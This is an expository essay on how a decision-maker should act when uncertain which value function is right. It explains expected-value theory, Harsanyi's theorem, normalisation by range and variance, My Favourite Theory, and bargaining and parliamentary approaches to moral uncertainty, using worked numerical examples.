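# How to Act When Uncertain Which Value Function Is Right

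## What does it mean for a policy to be uncertain about which values to follow?

A decision-maker faces value uncertainty when it has several candidate accounts of what is good and does not know which one is correct. This differs from uncertainty about consequences, such as a doctor not knowing which of two drugs will cure a patient. A doctor may know exactly what each drug does and still not know how to weigh a longer life against a less painful one. Philosophers study the problem as moral uncertainty, economists have a theory of random choice that bears on it, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) meet it when they try to infer from people's behaviour what a machine should aim for. The decision-maker can average the candidate accounts, pick one at random, guard against the worst case, ask somebody, or leave some options unranked, and these responses lead to different choices.

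### Value functions, policies and lotteries

A *value function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Economists usually call this a "utility function", and researchers who train AI systems call it a "reward function". A *menu* is the finite set of options available in a given choice. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which option to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each option.

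We call a policy uncertain about values if it works with several candidate value functions and assigns each a *credence*, the probability that that function is the right one. The credences add up to 1.

Some options lead to a sure outcome, while others are *lotteries*, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. The *expected value* of a lottery is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 3/4 chance of something worth 8 and a 1/4 chance of something worth 0 has an expected value of 6. The probabilities in a lottery concern which outcome will occur, whereas credences concern what value to assign to each outcome.

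Expected values make sense only if the sizes of the numbers carry information, which a ranking alone does not provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two fifty-fifty lotteries, one with outcomes valued at 2 and 4 and the other with outcomes valued at 0 and 5. The first has the higher expected value, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 does not change the ranking of the four outcomes, but it gives the second lottery the higher expected value, 5 against 3.

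### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes are in value. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a value of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

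Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
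- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes that lottery worse.

A person meets all four conditions exactly when there is a value function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. The proof follows the holiday example. The worst outcome gets a value of 0 and the best gets 1. Every other outcome gets a value equal to the chance of the best at which she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble on best or worst. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces any lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the larger chance. She does not need to do this arithmetic herself, since the theorem concerns the pattern of her preferences and not how she arrives at them.

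The value function is not unique. We could also assign 1 to Amsterdam, 4 to Bangkok and 5 to Cardiff. This multiplies every old number by four and adds one, which leaves every preference unchanged. Preferences between lotteries therefore determine a value function except for its zero point and its unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A value function's *scale* is the unit in which it measures differences.

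This freedom is harmless with a single value function, but with two it leaves no way to compare their units. Two travellers may rank every holiday lottery identically even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option. Their choices don't determine how many of one traveller's units equal one of the other's. Anyone who wants to add values from two candidate functions therefore has to get a common scale from another source.

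All four conditions have critics, though transitivity has fewer. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the options are two more people becoming literate and two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that anyone must be able to compare them. A ranking in which neither option is better and the two are not equal is an *incomplete preference*, and no single value function represents it. Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough risk of death for $10. Many people deny that they would, yet they take such a risk when they cross a busy street to pick up a $10 note.

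The best-known problem concerns independence and comes from choices like the following, which the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. Two lotteries each have 100 tickets. The first pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the sure $2,400. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing in either lottery, many people switch to the one with the $2,500 prize. Independence forbids the switch because the 66 tickets pay the same in both lotteries, before and after the change. It is still disputed whether people should change their choices or the condition should be dropped.

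### From a known value function to an uncertain one

The traditional theory treats what will happen as uncertain and the value function as known. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, instead treated a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable, a quantity with a probability distribution over its possible values, like tomorrow's temperature.

Chajewska and Koller's application to prenatal testing shows why somebody would want to treat a value function as uncertain. When a pregnant woman decides on a test for Down's syndrome, each outcome combines the test she takes, the condition of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost, what she learns and whether she can have another child. That makes 108 combinations, or 66 after removing the very unlikely ones. Interviewers got through about ten outcomes an hour, and practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that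 inconsistent answers rose sharply after the first few questions, as people tired. Clinics therefore had no realistic way to obtain a complete and accurate value function for each patient.

Chajewska and Koller instead modelled the population as several types of people. Within a type, the parameters *w* of a person's utility function follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. A matrix *A* turns those parameters into a utility for each outcome, and the person's stated answers *u* equal these utilities plus random error with variance σ². For a given type, the most probable parameters are the ones that minimise

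(1/2σ²) ‖*Aw* − *u*‖² + ½ (*w* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*w* − μ).

The left-hand term penalises distance from the person's answers, and the right-hand term penalises distance from what is typical of her type. Noisier answers mean a larger σ², which gives the type more weight in the estimate. On artificial data with known true parameters, this estimate had a lower error than one fitted to the answers alone.

The real data came from 51 women who had completed interviews about 22 outcomes. Models with several types fitted substantially better than models with one, and the best had three. The researchers tried no more than three types and warned that the sample was too small to reveal the true structure of the population. The results support the idea that the women's values fell into groups but don't establish how many.

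### Four sources of the uncertainty

An ambiguous instruction can create uncertainty about which value function is right. A manager tells an assistant to book the best flight to Rome, and the assistant does not know whether "best" means cheapest or fastest. Each reading corresponds to a different value function over flights. Asking the manager which one they meant would resolve the uncertainty.

Evidence about a person's values can be noisy when it consists of their choices, just as it is in the prenatal clinic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model of human choice usually used in AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. In this model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β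 grows they almost always choose the best option. An odd choice may be a mistake, so it shifts the credences without settling what the person values.

When an instruction is ambiguous or evidence is noisy, the decision-maker doesn't know an ordinary fact, such as what the manager meant or what the patient cares about. The decision-maker can assign probabilities to the possible answers, as with the weather, but only to the extent that the fact exists. The manager may have had nothing definite in mind, and Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which they do not always reduce to a common measure.

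Disagreement between people is harder to classify. Suppose 60% of a town would rank its options by one value function and 40% by another. If the policy serves one resident and nobody knows which, 0.6 is the probability that the first value function is that resident's. If it serves the whole town, 0.6 is a share of the population, and it is unclear what fact the policy could be missing. A larger survey would only measure that share more precisely, whereas more evidence about a hidden fact can move a credence towards 1. People who think there is a correct way to combine preferences can still say that a policy combines them correctly or incorrectly. Tan and colleagues doubt that combined preferences reliably reflect welfare or what is acceptable, and would have the people concerned negotiate standards instead.

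MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that when equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree on a moral question, each should become less confident of their own answer. People can also be uncertain about ethics even when they know all the consequences of their choices. In one of the book's examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that will protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows this, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

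Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts, can treat moral uncertainty as ignorance of a fact. Non-cognitivists cannot, because they think a moral judgment is closer to a desire than to a belief, which leaves nothing to have a credence in. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, sets out an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith that this view cannot be right. A person can be quite sure that truth-telling is slightly good, or unsure whether it is extremely good. Confidence and importance therefore vary separately, whereas a desire at any one moment seems to vary only in strength. Some non-cognitivists have answered by adding a further belief or attitude to the desire. Makins replies that people can want and not want the same thing at once, and that this ambivalence plays the role of doubt. He concludes that ambivalence calls for a different response from uncertain belief,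 so a non-cognitivist cannot simply apply the rules for credences.

Some people who accept that there are moral facts deny that uncertainty about them matters to what a person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism. Brian Weatherson defends it by objecting that a good person cares about other people's welfare, not about "doing right" in the abstract. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both. In their example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, and she thinks animal welfare probably has no moral weight but is not certain. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they do not, so choosing the foie gras would be a mistake of some kind. The example persuasively shows that moral doubt can bear on a choice when one option is never worse, but it leaves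 open how to choose when each option is worse under some candidate value function.

### The three-option example

A small example illustrates that harder problem. Two value functions assign different values to three options, and we stipulate that both functions use a common scale.

| Option | Value function 1 (credence 0.6) | Value function 2 (credence 0.4) | Credence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
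| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Averaging picks B, the option with the highest credence-weighted mean value. Drawing picks one value function at random in proportion to credence and takes the option it ranks highest, which gives A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. Following the likelier value function always picks A.

B is a *compromise option*, meaning that it is best under neither function but good under both. Philosophers have long used cases like this. In one by Frank Jackson, a doctor can prescribe a drug that nearly cures a skin complaint, or either of two others, one a perfect cure and the other fatal, but she can't tell which is which. MacAskill and colleagues built a similar case in which the doctor is uncertain about values instead of drugs. She can give a vial of medicine to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it equally between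 them, and she thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully or not at all. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, but MacAskill and colleagues judge it reckless to do anything else.

### Three things called a "mixture"

Writers on this subject often speak of a "mixture of value functions," a phrase with at least three meanings. The example distinguishes them.

A mixture can be a weighted average of the value functions. Adding 0.6 times function 1 to 0.4 times function 2 produces a new value function, shown in the right-hand column of the table. A policy that maximises the expected value of this new function takes B, and its choices between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, as any expected-value maximiser's do.

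A mixture can also be a random choice among policies. With probability 0.6, the decision-maker follows the policy that is best under function 1, and otherwise follows the one that is best under function 2. Drawing works this way. The randomness is part of how the decision-maker acts, and the decision-maker never chooses B.

Statisticians use "mixture" to describe observed choices. An observer who records 60 choices of A and 40 of C from the menu can summarise them as a 60–40 mixture of the two value functions. The record could come from one person who chooses at random each time, or from 100 people who each follow settled values. Chajewska and Koller's model is a mixture in this sense, with each woman belonging to one type. When a new patient arrives, the shares of the types are reasonable initial credences about her type, to revise as she answers questions.

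Switching from one meaning to another changes what a policy does. Someone could fit the 60–40 description to the 100 recorded choices, treat the two percentages as weights, and build a policy that maximises the weighted average. That policy would choose B every time, even though nobody in the record chose B.

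## What does a policy do if it averages the candidate value functions?

A policy that averages behaves exactly like a policy with no doubts about values. To see why, write pᵢ for the credence in value function vᵢ, and let a lottery L yield outcome o with probability L(o). The expected value of the lottery under vᵢ is Σₒ L(o) vᵢ(o). Averaging multiplies this by pᵢ and adds up the results for all the candidates:

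Σᵢ pᵢ Σₒ L(o) vᵢ(o) = Σₒ L(o) Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ(o) = Σₒ L(o) V(o), where V(o) = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ(o).

The first step only changes the order of addition. V gives each outcome the same number on every menu, so the policy maximises the expected value of one fixed function.

In the three-option example, V assigns 6 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. Someone certain that these were the true values would make the same choices from every menu, including menus of lotteries. An observer therefore can't tell from an averager's choices how many value functions it considers. Averaging a function that assigns 8, 7 and 2 with one that assigns 4, 7 and 6, with a credence of one half in each, also gives 6, 7 and 4.

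The equivalence holds only while the credences stay fixed. If a policy is uncertain which value function is right and can learn more before it acts, there is a reason to do so that doesn't apply to a policy that is already certain.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes averaging look hard to avoid. It concerns a group of people, each with preferences between lotteries that meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so that each person i has a value function vᵢ. We want an overall ranking of lotteries for the group. Harsanyi assumed that this ranking meets the same conditions, and that whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking treats them as equally good. It follows that the value function V behind the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

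V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b.

If we also require the overall ranking to favour any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The idea of the proof is to describe each lottery by the list of its expected values for the n people. If two lotteries have the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so V must be equal for both. V therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected value is halfway between their values for the two lotteries, and so is V, because V is an expected value too. With a biased coin, the fraction is no longer one half, but it is still the same for each person and for V. So V changes at a constant rate along a straight line from one list to another, and the only functions with that property are weighted sums plus a constant.

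Suppose we try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by rewarding balanced outcomes, scoring each outcome in the three-option example by the lower of its two values. A and C both score 0, so a coin toss between them also scores 0, while a sure outcome worth 5 under both functions scores 5. But the coin toss also has an expected value of 5 under each function, so both functions rank it equal to the sure outcome, while the overall ranking puts the sure outcome higher.

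To apply the theorem to value uncertainty, we replace the people with candidate value functions. A policy that has coherent preferences between lotteries, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its candidates are, must then maximise some weighted sum of the candidates. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so aᵢ need not equal the credence in vᵢ.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's use of von Neumann–Morgenstern value functions as measures of welfare. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, illustrates the objection with Juan and Sue, who would get the same welfare from every outcome. Juan enjoys gambling and Sue suffers anxiety attacks, so they choose differently between lotteries and have different value functions. Adding those functions mixes welfare with attitudes to risk. One reply is that a planner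 who ignored people's attitudes to risk would be paternalistic. Pivato doubts that a sum is the right way to respect those attitudes, and points out that they seem irrelevant when a decision involves no risk. He prefers to imagine that each person appoints a risk-neutral delegate who wants the same outcomes, and to add the delegates' value functions.

Pivato also proves a related theorem that determines the weights. He adds the condition that swapping any two people's positions leaves a social lottery equally good. We can then mix all the ways of assigning people to positions, which gives everyone the same average lottery, and compare two policies by comparing those averages. Everyone gets equal weight. But Pivato starts with a ranking of personal states, covering both mind and circumstances, that applies to everybody. That ranking provides the comparison between people that Harsanyi's premises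 lack.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers have reached the same formula by a different route, an analogy with uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons to choose an option its "choiceworthiness". They hold that when we can compare choiceworthiness across moral theories, we should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is averaging, with moral theories as the candidate value functions.

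Their main argument is that it would be arbitrary to have one rule for moral doubts and another for all other doubts. Suppose Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it's wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. It would be odd if she had to settle this before deciding whether to eat the chicken, as she would if the two kinds of doubt had different rules.

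MacAskill and colleagues argue that people can sensibly assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary and could not have been otherwise. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. MacAskill and colleagues are open to the view that people may reasonably be averse to risk, and if so, they think the same aversion should apply to moral uncertainty.

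The analogy is a good reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike once we have numbers to average, but it doesn't provide the common scale that averaging needs.

### Why the choice depends on the scale

Changing the unit of a value function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it can change which option an averaging policy chooses. The table below shows the credence-weighted averages in the three-option example when we multiply every value under function 2 by the same number.

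| Multiplier for function 2 | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.6 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | B |
| 10 | 6 | 32.2 | 40 | C |

Every row has the same two rankings of lotteries and the same credences, 0.6 and 0.4. The policy picks A when the multiplier is below about 0.64, B when it is between about 0.64 and 3.5, and C when it is higher.

The calculation uses the credence and the multiplier only as a product. With a credence of 0.4 and a multiplier of 10, function 2 has a weight of 4, against 0.6 for function 1. Dividing both weights by their sum gives about 0.87 and 0.13, so the policy makes the same choices as one with a credence of 0.87 in function 2 and no multiplier. An observer who knows the shape of both functions can work out the ratio of the weights from enough choices between lotteries, but not how much of that ratio comes from credence and how much from scale.

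We can't infer an averaging policy's credences from its choices without assuming a scale for the value functions, even if we watch it learn. Evidence that is three times as likely if function 2 is right triples the odds in its favour. This triples the ratio of the weights, regardless of how much of that ratio comes from credence and how much from scale. Offering the policy a bet on which function is right doesn't help either, because the prize has a value under each function, and those values are multiplied by the same unknown scale factors.

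Using a choice that two theories value in the same way as their common unit can produce inconsistent exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Suppose the utilitarian value of a life is its length and the prioritarian value is the square root of its length. Annie and Betty have each lived for 16 years, and a drug would give each of them nine more. Both theories imply that treating both women is twice as good as treating one, so treating one woman might serve as the unit. Treating one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale and 5 − 4 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If the women have lived for 64 years instead, treating one is still worth 9 on the utilitarian scale but only about 0.54 on the prioritarian scale,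 so one prioritarian unit equals nearly 17 utilitarian units.

MacAskill and colleagues think some philosophers go too far in concluding that we can never, or almost never, compare value across moral theories. People readily judge, for example, that killing an animal is much worse if animals have the same rights as humans than if they don't. These two views differ on a single issue, and what they share can fix a common scale. The philosopher Christian Tarsney likewise argues that precise comparisons are often possible among theories that share enough principles. The scale problem is therefore least severe for similar views, although utilitarianism and prioritarianism are similar and still hard to compare.

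### When a low-credence function dominates

Averaging gives each value function influence in proportion to its credence times the stakes under it. A function with almost no credence can therefore determine the choice if its stakes are large enough. Suppose we give a credence of 0.001 to a third function that assigns 10,000 to C and 0 to A and B, and reduce the credence in function 1 to 0.599. C now averages 14, while A and B average about 6 and 7.

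MacAskill and colleagues quote a larger example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, about someone unsure whether to maximise the total happiness in the world or the average. She can increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so will halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by 0.5. If she treats a unit of total happiness as equal to a unit of average happiness, she should increase the population unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters. Hedden argues that using a different ratio between the units would not solve the problem, since it would only change the population sizes at which one view swamps the other.

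Averaging has a worse problem when some values are infinite. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms somebody. He is almost certain that he should, but he has a small credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If we represent that ban by a value of minus infinity, averaging rules out the lie, however small his credence in the theory. But Doug should presumably also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, so averaging can't rank them.

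MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same thing happens with uncertainty about facts, such as when someone has a small credence in an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. They expect that whatever solves the factual problem will solve the moral one too. This shows that averaging is no worse for values than for facts, but it doesn't help somebody who has to decide now. They also suggest that we could fix the scale by the badness of the lie instead of the goodness of saving a life. Saving a life is then infinitely more important under utilitarianism than under the absolutist theory. If Doug spreads his credence over both ways of fixing the scale, averaging recommends the lie even when he gives the second way only about 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

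It isn't always a mistake to let an unlikely view decide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone with a 60% credence that eating meat is fine and a 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism. She only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so avoiding it seems sensible. They contrast her with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, because about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. Many people find Heiyau's behaviour fanatical, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that it is wrong. The two cases differ in degree, and the argument for averaging gives no point at which stakes should stop counting. We can reasonably object, however, to a view dominating because of an arbitrary choice of unit.

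In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces both swamping and the scale problem to how philosophers assign values to options. He proposes asking instead how much a person desires an option on the supposition that a given theory is true. This looks promising because a person may be able to compare the strengths of their own desires. But the scale then depends on the person, so two people with the same credences in the same theories could rightly act differently.

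### Normalising by range and by variance

If there is no fact about how two value functions compare, we can still adopt a rule for putting them on a common scale. Such a rule is a *normalisation*. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed to treat the best option as equally good under every function and the worst as equally bad. This normalises by range: we replace each value v with

(v − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

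MacAskill and colleagues use a case in which options A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 90 and 100 under another, with a credence of one half in each. Averaging these numbers directly gives 5, 49.5 and 50, so C wins narrowly. Normalising by range changes the values to 1, 0.9 and 0 under the first theory and 0, 0.9 and 1 under the second. The averages are then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, so B wins easily. In the report's three-option example, normalising by range leads to B whatever the multiplier for function 2.

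Lockhart defended his rule as a fair way to give each theory the same influence. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that only people, not theories, can be treated unfairly, and that equalising the best and worst options across theories is only one of many possible rules. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli when there is a true comparison between the theories' values. When there isn't, they think giving theories "equal say", in proportion to credence, is a reasonable way to avoid favouring any of them.

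But they deny that normalising by range achieves this. Suppose Sophie has a 1% credence in a theory that divides all acts into permitted and forbidden, with little difference within each group, and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion people in agony to 10 billion lives saved. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Normalising by range makes a lie under the first theory as bad as forcing 10 billion people into agony under the second, so she would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the first theory were 0.000001%.

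MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalising by *variance*, the average squared distance of a function's values from their mean. We subtract the mean from each value and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose one function values five options at 10 and five at 0, while another values one at 10, one at 0 and eight at 5. Both have a range of 10, but their standard deviations are 5 and about 2.24. After normalising, the gap between the best and worst options is 2 units under the first function and about 4.5 under the second, so a function no longer gains influence by putting nearly all the options at the extremes.

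Two formal arguments based on results by Owen Cotton-Barratt also support normalising by variance. The first measures a function's influence by its distance from the nearest function that values all options equally, since such a function never affects a choice. With two options, each value function is a point on a graph, and the functions that value both options equally form a diagonal line. The distance from a point to that line is proportional to the function's standard deviation, and this holds for any number of options, so functions with equal variance have equal influence. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. It measures how much the resulting decision improves, according to a given function, when we slightly raise our credence in that function. Variance is the only normalisation that makes this gain equal for all functions.

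Variance has one weakness that range does not, which is that it depends on how we count options. MacAskill and colleagues give four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0 under one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 under another. Both variances are 54. If we describe the last option as two options with no important difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. They propose giving each option a size, or *measure*, which is divided when we split the option, so that the variance stays the same. This works, but it replaces the arbitrary choice of a scale with an arbitrary choice of how much each option counts.

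### How an unchosen option can change the choice

A normalisation also needs a set of options over which to calculate each function's range or variance. One possibility is the menu, which is the set of options on offer. Suppose the menu contains x and y, and the credences are 0.6 in function 1 and 0.4 in function 2. Option x is worth 1 under function 1 and 0 under function 2, while y is worth 0 under function 1 and 1 under function 2. Both functions have a range of 1, so x averages 0.6, y averages 0.4 and the policy picks x.

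Now add z, which is worth −9 under function 1 and 0 under function 2. Nobody would choose z, because it is worse than y under both functions, but adding it increases the range of function 1 to 10. This shrinks the normalized difference between x and y under function 1.

| Option | Function 1, normalised | Function 2, normalised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
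| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy now picks y. Using variance gives the same reversal, because the standard deviation of function 1 rises from 0.5 to about 4.5, while that of function 2 hardly changes.

This violates *contraction consistency*, the condition that removing options nobody would choose should not affect the choice. It also means that averaging no longer amounts to maximising one fixed value function. The policy still maximises a weighted sum on each menu, but the weights change from menu to menu.

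We could instead normalise once over all conceivable options, which would keep the scale fixed. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer normalising over the menu, mainly because nobody can survey all conceivable options well enough to calculate a variance. They point out that contraction consistency matters in elections partly because voters can misreport their preferences, which theories cannot do. They also cite work arguing that people with cyclic preferences can avoid being exploited. These replies address the harm that inconsistency might do, but they give no reason why z should count in favour of y.

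Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalising only over undominated options, those with no alternative that is at least as good under every function and better under at least one. This removes z from the calculation, so the policy chooses x again. But suppose we replace z with w, which is worth −9 under function 1 and 2 under function 2. Because w is the best option under function 2, it stays in the calculation. The averages for x, y and w are then 0.6, 0.74 and 0.4, so the policy again switches from x to y because of an option it doesn't take.

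### My Favourite Theory

A simpler way to avoid the scale problem is to not compare values across theories at all, and to follow whichever moral theory we find most credible. This rule, called My Favourite Theory, selects A in the three-option example. In *In defence of my favourite theory*, Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argued that it gives consistent choices over time, and that its main rivals either allow a moral version of exploitation through circular preferences or need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories.

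The rule ignores stakes, so it follows a value function with 51% credence over one with 49%, even when the choice matters little under the first and a great deal under the second. Its choice also depends on how we count value functions. Suppose we learn that function 1 comes in two versions, each with a credence of 0.3, which differ only in some remote case. Function 2, at 0.4, now has the highest credence, so the rule's choice changes from A to C, while averaging would still select B.

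MacAskill and colleagues report that Gustafsson and Torpman respond by counting two theories as one if we are certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that any real person's credence would then be divided among a great many theories. They imagine Tracy, who has a 2% credence in utilitarianism and a 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism that differ only in very rare cases. In the choice she faces, all 98 versions oppose utilitarianism, yet under My Favourite Theory she should still follow utilitarianism. She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, a rule called My Favourite Option, but that rule, like My Favourite Theory, ignores stakes.

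Gustafsson later argued, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that My Favourite Theory sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory in which the person has any credence. He argued that the same problem affects My Favourite Option and normalising by variance.

A series of three offers shows how this can happen to the last two. A policy has a credence of one third in each of three value functions, and declining an offer is always worth 0. Accepting the first offer is worth 1, 1 and −3 under the three functions. Accepting the second is worth 1, −3 and 1, and accepting the third is worth −3, 1 and 1. Normalising over each menu of two options makes the difference between accepting and declining the same size under every function, so the policy follows the majority and accepts each time. My Favourite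 Option also accepts each time. After three offers the total is −1 under every function, whereas declining all three would have been worth 0. Averaging on a fixed scale declines each offer, because its average value is −1/3. Rules that avoid comparing stakes can therefore leave a policy worse off under every value function it has credence in, which is the strongest reason to compare stakes, even roughly.

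### Bargaining and parliaments

Another group of proposals treats the choice as a negotiation. Each moral theory has a representative, and the decision-maker does what the representatives would agree on. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea as an imaginary parliament and called it a kind of metaphor.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make it precise with a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Let uᵢ be an option's expected value under function i, and let dᵢ be the value under function i of the *disagreement point*, the result if the parties fail to agree. Among the options that are at least as good as disagreement under every function, we choose the one that maximises

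(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

This product solves the scale problem. Suppose that in the three-option example disagreement is worth 0 under both functions. B scores 7^0.6 × 7^0.4 = 7, and A and C each score 0. Multiplying every value under function 2 by 10, including the disagreement value, multiplies every score by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so B still wins. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the scores either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

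It is hard to say what the disagreement point should be, because no real parties are negotiating. If it is the average result of drawing one value function at random, it is worth 6 under function 1 and 4 under function 2. B is then the only one of the three options that improves on disagreement under both functions, though a lottery with about an 88% chance of B and a 12% chance of A scores slightly higher. If disagreement instead means doing nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0 under function 1 and −50 under function 2, then A scores about 19 and B about 16. The policy picks A because disagreement is so bad under function 2 that its representative is in a weak bargaining position.

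Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider setting the disagreement point at the worst available value under each function. But then adding an option that isn't chosen can again change the result. When only x and y are available, the bargaining solution is a lottery with a 60% chance of x. Adding z lowers the disagreement value under function 1 from 0 to −9, and the solution becomes y for certain. They therefore favour a disagreement point that dominated options can't affect.

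The logarithm of the product is a credence-weighted sum of log(uᵢ − dᵢ). Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so a gain counts for less under a value function where uᵢ is already far above dᵢ, and this favours compromise. Suppose James has a fixed sum to divide between fighting poverty and helping animals, with a credence of p that only the first matters and 1 − p that only the second does. If value rises in proportion to spending, averaging puts all the money into one cause unless the two have equal expected value. Bargaining from a disagreement point of 0 gives a share p of the money to fighting poverty.

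Many people would approve of that division. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which one natural proposal is that a donor should split her earnings 60–40. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version of bargaining that gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt notice that their formula treats dividing the money and tossing a weighted coin to send all of it to one cause as equally good, because the two options have the same expected value under each theory. Few people who want to divide the money would be as happy to toss the coin, so the formula gives the popular answer for what seems to be the wrong reason.

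Bargaining also gives different answers depending on whether we consider decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has a credence of one half in each of two theories. The table gives the value of each combination of choices under the first theory and then the second.

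| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, bargaining leads her to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, bargaining leads her to toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both. Averaging on the scale in the table leads her to the option worth 9 either way. Bargaining's dependence on how she groups her decisions seems a serious defect, because nobody can consider all their decisions at once and there is no single right way to divide them up.

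Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, specify the parliamentary version differently. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. In the three-option example, 60 delegates would start out voting for A and 40 for C. That gives an expected value of 6 under function 1 and 4 under function 2, so both sides gain by agreeing on B. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the decision-maker doesn't end up acting on an unpopular view by chance. Real politicians would soon notice how the winner is chosen, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates don't.

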